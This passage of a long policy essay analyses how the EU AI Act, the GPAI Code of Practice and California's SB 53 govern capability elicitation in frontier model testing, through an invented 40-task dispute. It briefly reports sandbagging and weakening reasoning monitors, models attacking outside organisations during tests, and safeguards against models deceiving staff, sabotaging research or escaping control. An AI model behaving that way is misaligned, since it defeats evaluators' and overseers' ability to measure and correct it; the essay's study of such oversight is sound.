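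The Code has some protection against this. The developer must run the benchmarks under the same measure as its other evaluations, which appears to restore the duty of state-of-the-art elicitation, and must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error. If it already knows that the successor handles long tasks better, it cannot rely on the comparison. Even so, few benchmarks are both lightweight and fully elicited, and the glossary does not define "lightweight", so the comparison still depends on how the developer runs it.

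### Reasons on file

Because Appendix 3 leaves so much open, a developer's reasons for its choices matter. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model's release. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and, if they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method to comply, their justification for choosing it. The AI Office can ask for all of this information.

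Such a record lets a regulator judge the choice of budget by what was known at the time. Once a re-test has shown 60%, a budget of 10 million tokens looks careless, and it is hard to recall how it looked before. If the record shows that the engineers tried 10, 30 and 50 million tokens on a subset of tasks and that the score stopped rising at 10, the choice was defensible even though it proved wrong. If it shows that they stopped because of a launch date, the regulator hardly needs an expert to find fault with the choice.

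Measure 10.1 leaves a gap by letting Signatories compile their justifications when the AI Office requests them, instead of keeping them in one place. This saves paperwork, but it also means a developer's lawyers can assemble the explanation after a dispute has begun. An email or log from the week of the test would be better evidence than a memorandum written later, so a careful regulator would ask when each document was written.

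The Model Report, which the AI Office receives by the time of release, partly fills the gap. It must explain how the developer elicited the model, what access and other resources the testers had, why the risks are acceptable, and what safety margin the developer applied. Measure 4.1 requires that margin to account for possible under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but again sets no figure.

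Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the Code leaves developers too much control over their own account, because it demands justifications but lets developers decide what an adequate one is and how much to disclose. She does not want regulators to fix the standards, which she considers too optimistic given the pace of the technology. She proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which a developer has to make a judgment call, such as when to stop testing, and that each developer be required to say what it chose at every point. For elicitation, this would at least make companies' answers comparable and make it much harder to leave out the token budget.

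### What companies report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, took one model from each of eight companies and compared what the company had published about it with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported elicitation techniques. The institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Anthropic reported that its testers used flexible token limits in cyber tests and revised prompts after studying failures. It also reported using versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the usual refusals for tests on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's document on GPT-5 mentioned similar versions, harnesses and prompts, but did not specify which of these each test used. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. For tests of machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs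 of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total for each.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. Anthropic counted the best of 5 attempts in a virology test, and OpenAI counted the best of 12 in some of its cyber tests. If a model solves a task one time in five and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts and a 93% chance in 12. Both companies could call their methods state of the art, but their scores would not be comparable.

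These entries record what companies wrote, so "Not Mentioned" does not prove that a company did no elicitation. Two of the five models without an entry, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, came out months before the Code, and Meta had announced that it would not sign. A list of techniques also does not show that a company used them well. Based on these entries, an outsider in late 2025 could start to assess elicitation at only three of the eight companies.

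Company policies show a similar spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justified its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match those who might misuse the model. OpenAI scored 90%, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but did not quantify them. For taking account of later improvements such as fine-tuning and better harnesses, the best score was 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less.

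Stelling and colleagues used judgment to score written commitments, and they warned that a company might do more than it promises. Still, matching misuse actors is one of the few minimums in Appendix 3.2, and it is striking that five companies showed no awareness of it in their policies. When the Code appeared, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that the chapter's minimum went far beyond what the industry was doing. If so, a developer cannot defend its testing by showing that it did as much as its competitors.

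OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document on risks and tests released with the model in September 2026, shows how much a single testing choice can matter. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests, assuming that a model may well be able to do a dangerous task it declines. She called the choice defensible and partly disclosed, but thought the card presented a decision about which error to prefer as if it were a technical matter.

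In a 40-task test with 8 solutions and 6 refusals, this rule would raise the score from 20% to 35%. It deals with refusals without fine-tuning and errs on the side of caution, but it does not help with tasks that the model attempted and failed because it ran out of tokens. Martino Lena also reported that, according to the card, monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch sandbagging, so the duty to minimise deception may become harder to meet as models improve.

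### Who may test

Since the summer of 2026 the AI Office has worked more on who does the testing than on how much testing they do. The European Commission had already held workshops on who should test in December 2024, with more than 70 organisations, and in April 2025. The first shaped its Network of Evaluators. In June 2026 the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators under the Code.

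In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the AI Office explained that outside evaluators should have expertise in the risk and skill in testing, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It wants a system for scoring evaluators on both points. Nineteen organisations took part in the online workshop on 15 July, where participants welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications, including how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office added that its views may change as the field develops.

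This would define one of the open terms in Appendix 3.5, "adequately qualified", more precisely but leave the level of elicitation open. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, so the scores would apply to a developer's outside testers but not automatically to the people who re-test its model in a dispute.

On 27 November the AI Office announced another workshop, on embedded evaluations, for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments in which qualified outsiders get "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asked how long such access should last, whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, when a developer may redact or delay their findings, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment.

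An embedded evaluator could directly check whether testing matched the expected use by comparing the harness that the developer's product team uses with the one its safety testers got. An evaluator with ordinary access would have to infer this. But these are questions for a workshop, and the Code does not require embedded evaluation.

The Code also does not require developers to give any particular evaluator access. Martino Lena mentioned that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, days before its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. Leaving out one institute would not breach Appendix 3.5 if a qualified outside evaluator had tested the model or one of the exceptions applied. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report.

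The Commission could also tighten the open terms through enforcement. Its powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, including questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, complained in October that companies did not seem to give testing enough time and resources, according to Al Jadeed's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بكوارث أمنية كبرى.. وتحذير من العامين المقبلين!*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) quoted her as mentioning guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

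Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so that guidance could give force to a figure for testing time without any change to the Code. There is a precedent for filling gaps this way. In July 2026 a taskforce of signatories and AI Office staff discussed how monitoring of released models should feed into risk assessment, and Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* described such meetings as where the Commission works out the details. The article did not list elicitation among the subjects of that session.

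### The 40-task dispute under the final Code

In this version of the invented dispute, the developer has signed the final Code and the regulator is the AI Office. As before, the model solved 8 of 40 tasks in the developer's test, which allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, and 24 in the re-test, which used a newer harness and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

The AI Office should already have some of the evidence. The Model Report had to describe the elicitation and the testers' resources, so it should include the budget of 10 million tokens, along with five randomly chosen attempts. Suppose the developer's agent ran out of tokens on the 16 additional tasks that the regulator solved. The chance that five random attempts out of 40 include at least one of those 16 is about 94%. An official who read the samples would probably have seen an agent stop in the middle of its work. That would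 have been a good reason to ask whether more tokens would have helped, though not proof that they would.

The regulator's simplest argument is that the test fell short of the minimum for expected use. If the developer was planning a product that lets the model work for 100 million tokens at a time, a test with a tenth of that probably did not match the expected use, and the regulator does not need to argue about the state of the art. The developer might object that the appendix lists tools and harnesses, not computing power, as examples of the use context, but the preamble includes an express instruction to signatories to consider the computing resources available when the model runs.

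The minimum for misuse is harder to apply because it depends on how much the relevant attackers would spend. The Code gives a figure for attackers in its rules on protecting models against theft, where developers must consider outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At an assumed price of €5 per million tokens, the regulator's re-test cost €20,000 and the developer's test €2,000, so such a group could easily afford either. But the regulator could apply the figure to misuse only by analogy, and the developer would answer that its own scenario involved a lone criminal. They would then dispute whether that scenario was reasonable.

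The developer's file matters for both arguments. If it contains trial runs in which larger budgets did not improve results, or evidence of what attackers were spending at the time, the developer has a reasonable case. If it contains no reasons, the developer has breached Measure 10.1. That breach is easy to prove, but it does not show that the test was inadequate. The file should also show whether outside evaluators tested the model and, if not, whether the developer relied on a comparison with an older model at 10 million tokens.

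Nobody has yet run the old harness with the larger budget. The Code makes this feasible because the developer's evaluation had to be reproducible, and one way to show that is to release the code, test environment and elicitation techniques securely to the AI Office. The AI Office may soon have help with such work. In November 2026, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported that a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini will build cyber evaluations for the office and carry out technical assessments on demand.

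If the old harness solves 22 tasks with 100 million tokens, the developer would have to defend 10 million tokens as "adequate" and enough to minimise under-elicitation, and could rely on little except the reasons in its file. If the old harness solves only 9, and the newer harness did not exist before the release, the original test may well have met Appendix 3.2. The regulator would then have to ask when the developer learned of the new harness and whether it updated its Model Report within a reasonable time.

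## What following the Code or a standard proves under the EU AI Act

A developer whose records show that it met every requirement of Appendix 3 has kept its commitments under the Code. But the legal duty to test comes from the AI Act. Under Article 55(2), following a code counts towards meeting that duty, but it carries less weight than following a harmonised standard.

### The Code, a standard or the developer's own evidence

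The Act gives developers of models with systemic risk three ways to show that they meet their duties, including the duty to evaluate their models. They may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". They may follow a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one creates a presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers the duty. Or they may instead demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

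| Route | What the developer gets | What remains to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Whether it followed the Code, and whether that was enough |
| Harmonised standard | A presumption of conformity | Whether the standard covers the duty, and whether the Commission can prove a breach all the same |
| Its own means | Nothing in advance | Whether those means are adequate, which the developer has to show |

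The Act does not specify how much a developer proves by relying on a code. Adherence cannot be conclusive proof, because signatories accept in the preamble of the final Code that it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55(2) is also hard to read as creating a presumption of compliance for codes, since it uses the word "presumption" only for standards. The law firm UGGC Avocats nevertheless wrote in *AI Act* (2025) that signing should give developers a presumption of compliance with the duties the Code covers.

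Without a presumption, the developer has an accepted way to make its case, but the Commission may still find it unconvincing. Of the four weights a protocol can have, the Code's is probably closest to "one piece of evidence". That evidence is strong where the text is specific, as on reporting deadlines, and weaker where the developer has interpreted an open term such as "state of the art".

Signatories also accept that they should interpret the Code purposively, in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The preamble gives the rapid pace of AI development as the reason. A developer that gives its testers exactly 20 business days, the Code's example of enough time, can't expect much credit if everyone on the team knew the test harness was crashing for the first 15. Purposive reading can also help a developer that departs from one of the Code's examples but tests better.

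Article 56, on codes in general, does not make following the Code any more conclusive as proof of compliance. It requires the AI Office and the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and to monitor whether it achieves its objectives. The Board reviewed and endorsed the Code, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. That endorsement covers the text, so it does not establish that a developer's token budget was adequate. Article 56 also provides for key performance indicators "as appropriate". The hours target that the drafters abandoned in March 2025 therefore had a basis in the Act, and a later version of the Code could include another figure.

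The word "until" in Article 55(2) could cause problems once a harmonised standard is published. Read literally, it ends developers' right to rely on the Code at that point, even if the standard covers documentation well and elicitation hardly at all. Recital 117 points to a milder reading, in which the AI Office must first find that the standard suitably covers the relevant duties. A developer would still do well to keep following the Code on whatever the standard leaves out, although it might then have to present this as its own adequate means of compliance.

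### Standards for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be in force yet. The Commission's first request to the European standards bodies under its AI policy, in May 2023, was for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those standards ran late, which is partly why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the new dates as December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In December 2026, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler still described the choice for developers of general-purpose models as signing the Code or complying with its chapters in another way, and did not mention a standard.

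If the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, the Act lets it write "common specifications" itself. Following these gives the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. A token budget in a common specification would therefore protect a developer better than the same figure in the Code, even if the same officials had written both.

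Under EU product law, when the standards bodies replace an edition of a standard, the Commission publishes the date on which the old edition stops giving a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer that keeps using the old edition after that date is not automatically in breach, but it has to use other evidence to prove compliance. This works fairly well for a lawnmower, because the main question is whether it met the rules when it went on the market. The duty to evaluate an AI model continues after release, so a developer could have the presumption in March and lose it in September without changing anything.

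The presumption also has limits while a standard is current. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, an Irish builder bought crushed rock for the floors of a youth centre, and the floors cracked when pyrite in the rock swelled. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard that implemented a European one, and EU law presumed that products meeting the European standard were fit for use. The Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind the Irish court when it applied the ordinary law on the sale of goods. The European standard also did not bind the Irish court on how or when to establish that the rock met the contract.

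The case concerned a contract between two companies and an older directive on construction products, so it does not decide how a presumption under the AI Act would work. But it suggests that a developer could satisfy the AI Office by following a standard and still lose to a victim who sues under national law and presents a later, better test as evidence. This may be good for incentives, since Shavell's model gives a reason to keep liability alongside a regulatory minimum.

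### What signatories gain, and who signed

The Commission promised "reduced burden and increased legal certainty" to developers who sign and adhere to the Code, in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Non-signatories would have to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. They could also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they work.

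In its questions and answers for signatories, the Commission wrote that it would treat a company that had signed the Code but not yet implemented all of it as acting in good faith. That leniency ended when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not they signed.

None of this sets a required level of elicitation. A signatory knows which document the AI Office will use to judge its testing and can expect fewer requests, but it does not know whether 10 million tokens per attempt is enough.

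The last benefit concerns fines. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the developer made under a code. Under the guidelines, these commitments may reduce the fine, but neither text gives a percentage, so a developer can't calculate how much signing would save it.

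With invented numbers, Calfee and Craswell's formula gave a flat fine of €10 million where developers had a fairly clear idea of the legal limit and €25 million where they did not. The cap for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, which is enough for the first fine but not the second. The cap reaches €25 million at a turnover of about €833 million. For a small developer with a very capable model, the regulator therefore has more reason to make the rule clearer, because it cannot make up for vagueness with a larger fine.

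Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, which she calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It is therefore in the same position as the full signatories in disputes over testing, but it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, one of the largest developers, refused to sign any of the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The Commission said the Code would reduce legal uncertainty.

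### From a request to a judgment

A dispute over testing can begin in several ways. The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an official reading a Model Report may question the token budget. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 set out the next steps.

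| Step | What happens | What a fixed protocol would change |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The AI Office may talk to the developer first, then requests documents by a deadline | It could ask for logs and check them against the protocol, instead of asking for the reasons behind each choice |
| Commission evaluation | The AI Office or its appointed experts test the model | Complete logs could make a re-test unnecessary for judging the original test, but not for judging the risk |
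| Measures | The Commission can request safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model; it can also make the developer's own offer binding | Almost nothing, because the issue is the risk now |
| Preliminary findings | The developer sees the case against it and replies | The largest saving, since nobody has to argue about what "state of the art" meant at the time |
| Decision and fine | The Commission must find a breach, committed intentionally or negligently | It would be hard to call a developer that followed the protocol negligent |
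| Court | The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court | The judges could check compliance as a question of fact |

The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model either to assess compliance when the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing. A careful developer would use that dialogue to share its trial runs. If the runs show why its engineers stopped at 10 million tokens, for example, the AI Office has less reason to test the model with 100 million.

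In testing disputes, the requirement of intent or negligence matters more than the size of the cap on fines. A regulator who gets 60% can show that the developer's test missed something, and perhaps that the test fell short of Article 55. To justify a fine, the Commission must also show that the developer at least ought to have known better. Following a protocol would help the developer even if the protocol had no formal legal weight. A company that followed published instructions on token budgets can hardly have been careless in choosing its budget, unless it had evidence that the instructions were out of date.

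The General Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. EU courts have traditionally been more cautious about complex technical judgments. They check that the evidence is accurate, complete and capable of supporting the Commission's conclusion, but do not redo the assessment. Whether elicitation was adequate is that kind of judgment. Under an open standard, the AI Office's view of good testing could therefore carry considerable weight, which is a drawback for developers who dislike numerical rules. If the rule were a token count, a judge could check compliance by reading the log.

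Shorter disputes would also help the AI Office, which had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and that such a small office should concentrate on the developers of the most capable models. Kaplow's case for standards over rules assumed that few parties would come before the regulator. Here there are few developers, but their technical disputes are long, so the regulator's limited time is an argument for rules that his frequency condition doesn't account for.

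### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, and Borak (2026) reported the requests the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

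A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received a request. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright group alone at more than 30.

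The safety questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring of the model's use after release, outside evaluators' access, and how developers handle outside safety recommendations. Token budgets and harnesses do not appear in public accounts of the questions. The question about access is still relevant to elicitation, because an evaluator who can't switch off refusals or run long attempts will probably under-elicit the model.

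The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but companies have a legal duty to answer them, according to Euractiv. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine the company for silence. Mondaq describes fines for ignoring a request and also for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The fines for bad answers could be more useful in a testing dispute. If a developer chose its testing budget to meet a launch date but gave the Commission an invented scientific reason, the false answer would be a much clearer breach than the testing itself, which is open to debate.

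In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests, and several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Both American companies had admitted that their models attacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to these incidents.

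Virkkunen also said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The Commission thus seems to start with informal contact and use its formal powers later, as Article 91 permits. Outsiders may therefore never learn how the AI Office judged a developer's testing unless the matter reaches a published decision. No public record of an evaluation, preliminary findings or a fine over testing has followed so far.

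### Filling gaps by guidance

Until somebody brings a case, the AI Office can interpret the Code's open terms through guidance. TVN24 reported that the guidance on evaluations Virkkunen mentioned in October went to companies along with the requests. Such guidance could, for example, clarify the Code's call for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, pointed out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

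Some companies' safety policies include a marginal-risk clause, which lets them relax their own limits if a competitor has already released a model with similar dangers. On 17 July 2026 the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that signed the Code, that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin adds that the office also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and that the office published its report of the meeting on 3 August, the day after its enforcement powers began.

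The clauses matter for elicitation because, without them, a developer that finds a dangerous capability before release might respond that a rival's model has it too. If that response always worked, thorough testing would cost money without affecting the outcome. The AI Office narrowed this excuse without changing the Code, in a report published two and a half weeks after a meeting.

The Commission also publishes longer interpretations, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October study of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets one commitment by the ordinary meaning of its words, then by the surrounding text and related law, and then by its purpose. It compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A similar study of Appendix 3 could produce a checklist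 for "state-of-the-art elicitation", which would provide part of a prescribed protocol.

Under EU case law, the European Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will use its powers, and it can't depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons. A token budget in formal guidelines could therefore protect developers who rely on it fairly well, although a court would remain free to interpret the Act differently. A remark at a taskforce meeting gives much less protection, as does the provisional report on evaluators' qualifications that the Commission published in October, because guidance that is easier to revise gives developers less certainty.

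The AI Office could use guidance to gain control over definitions that, as Martino Lena complains, companies still largely set themselves. She also mentions Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would let officials watch the decision to stop testing instead of reconstructing it from documents.

### The 40-task dispute under Article 55

This section uses the same invented case, in which the model solved 8 of 40 tasks in the developer's test and 24 in the AI Office's re-test, but changes the developer's legal position.

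If the developer signed the Code, the AI Office starts from the Model Report and asks whether the test met Appendix 3. Following the Code earns only limited credit, because "adequate" computing power is open to interpretation. Suppose the missing run is done and the old harness solves 22 tasks with the larger budget. The Commission could find that the developer under-elicited, and the developer's defence would then depend on how much it was at fault. If its engineers had tried several budgets on a few tasks and seen no gain, it may escape a fine even though the test was inadequate. If they had seen the score still rising at 10 million, it was at least negligent, and its commitments under the Code could lower the fine, though it is unknown by how much.

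A developer that refused to sign the Code cannot use it to demonstrate compliance, so it has to explain its testing to the AI Office and persuade the Commission that 10 million tokens were adequate. The missing run hurts it more than it would hurt a signatory, because unresolved doubt about the budget tends to count against the party that has to show adequacy. The developer would be wise to pay about €20,000 for the run.

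If a harmonised standard had existed and had fixed the budget at 10 million tokens, the developer would have a presumption of conformity, which the Commission would have to rebut. A score of 24 in a different harness would not be enough, because it would not show that a test under the standard should have found the capability. A score of 22 in the developer's own harness would be much better evidence, but it would mostly count against the standard. The Commission could then stop the standard from giving a presumption in future, but it would still struggle to fine a company for having followed it.

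The Commission's power over the model itself would be the same in all three cases. If its evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it could request safeguards at once, regardless of who was right about the earlier test. The developer might reply that the confidence interval around 60% still includes its 50% threshold. A court asked to uphold a fine would give that reply some weight, but an official deciding whether to wait for another 40 tasks would give it less.

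## California's frontier AI laws and the first complaint under them

California holds each large developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, whereas the AI Office judges testing against a Code that independent chairs drafted. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and by 10 February a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. In September 2026 the state added SB 813, which began as a plan to protect developers from lawsuits if an approved private body certified their models. New York's RAISE Act also makes developers publish and follow their own frameworks, and Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits.

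### A framework that the developer writes

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the most capable models, in 2024. He then convened a working group on the subject, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

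A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. Several concern testing, including how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties, and reviews the results before a release or extensive internal use. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Because the duty is to describe an approach, a developer that largely ignores outside standards could probably comply by saying so.

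SB 53 sets no minimum effort for elicitation. It doesn't specify a token budget, number of attempts, harness or tester qualifications, or require testing to be "adequate". The verb "elicit" appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deception that a tester set out to provoke. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far third parties were involved. It can omit the token budget and redact trade secrets.

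A developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same cap applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false or misleading statements. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. By Calfee and Craswell's formula, with the same invented numbers as before and a dollar treated as a euro, $1 million would be enough only if the developer could estimate the legal limit to within one day of testing either way. The total could be higher if one poor test counted as several violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them.

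The Act contains a complete safe harbour, but only for reporting incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule complies with California's by doing so. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, so it can no longer argue that it did something equally good. The Act has no similar safe harbour for testing. Section 5 also preserves every duty and remedy under other laws, so following a framework does not protect a developer from a lawsuit by a victim.

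Because the law penalizes developers for departing from their frameworks, each specific promise gives the Attorney General something to enforce. A developer that promises at least 50 million tokens per attempt breaks the law if it uses 40 million, while one that promises "appropriate elicitation" breaks it only if somebody can prove that its elicitation was inappropriate. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by writing precise frameworks than vague ones, which is the opposite of what a legislature would want.

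Anthropic's response to the law fits this incentive. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remained voluntary. She was writing for the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI, so she is not neutral, but anyone can check her claim by comparing the two documents.

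She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original Responsible Scaling Policy. He thought its binding commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. That pressure affects elicitation most, because weak testing is the easiest way to conclude that a capability is lacking. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's commitment to pause development.

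### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first launch at the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but applied it as a precaution. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, so the company could not rule it out. In one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor.

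The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which includes a table of the risk and required safeguards for each level. At the High level for cybersecurity, the table requires protection against theft of the model, protection against misuse by customers, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from harming its own developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The table sets no condition on them other than large-scale internal deployment.

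The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had reached the High level and released the model without these safeguards. It alleged that this broke SB 53 because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, *Fortune*). The system card gives some support to the factual part of the claim. In it, OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that its framework calls for.

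OpenAI answered that it did not need the safeguards. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only where High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

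Two passages in the framework favour OpenAI's reading. The risk description has the danger from a model that could escape OpenAI's controls arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A second table, which covers abilities that OpenAI was still researching, requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that has both long-range autonomy and a High capability in any category. OpenAI can argue that this requirement would be pointless if every model at High needed the safeguards anyway.

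Two parts of the framework weaken that argument. At the High level for biology, the first table requires no misalignment safeguards, so the second table adds something even on the Midas Project's reading. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. That would let OpenAI make this claim in a safeguards report, with supporting evidence, but not use it as a reason to skip the report.

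Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher names two other commentators who agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of reaching High, but adds "probably" after them. The unconditional reading is more natural, but that "probably" suggests that the doubt did not originate with OpenAI.

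### A condition without a test

If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and no settled threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

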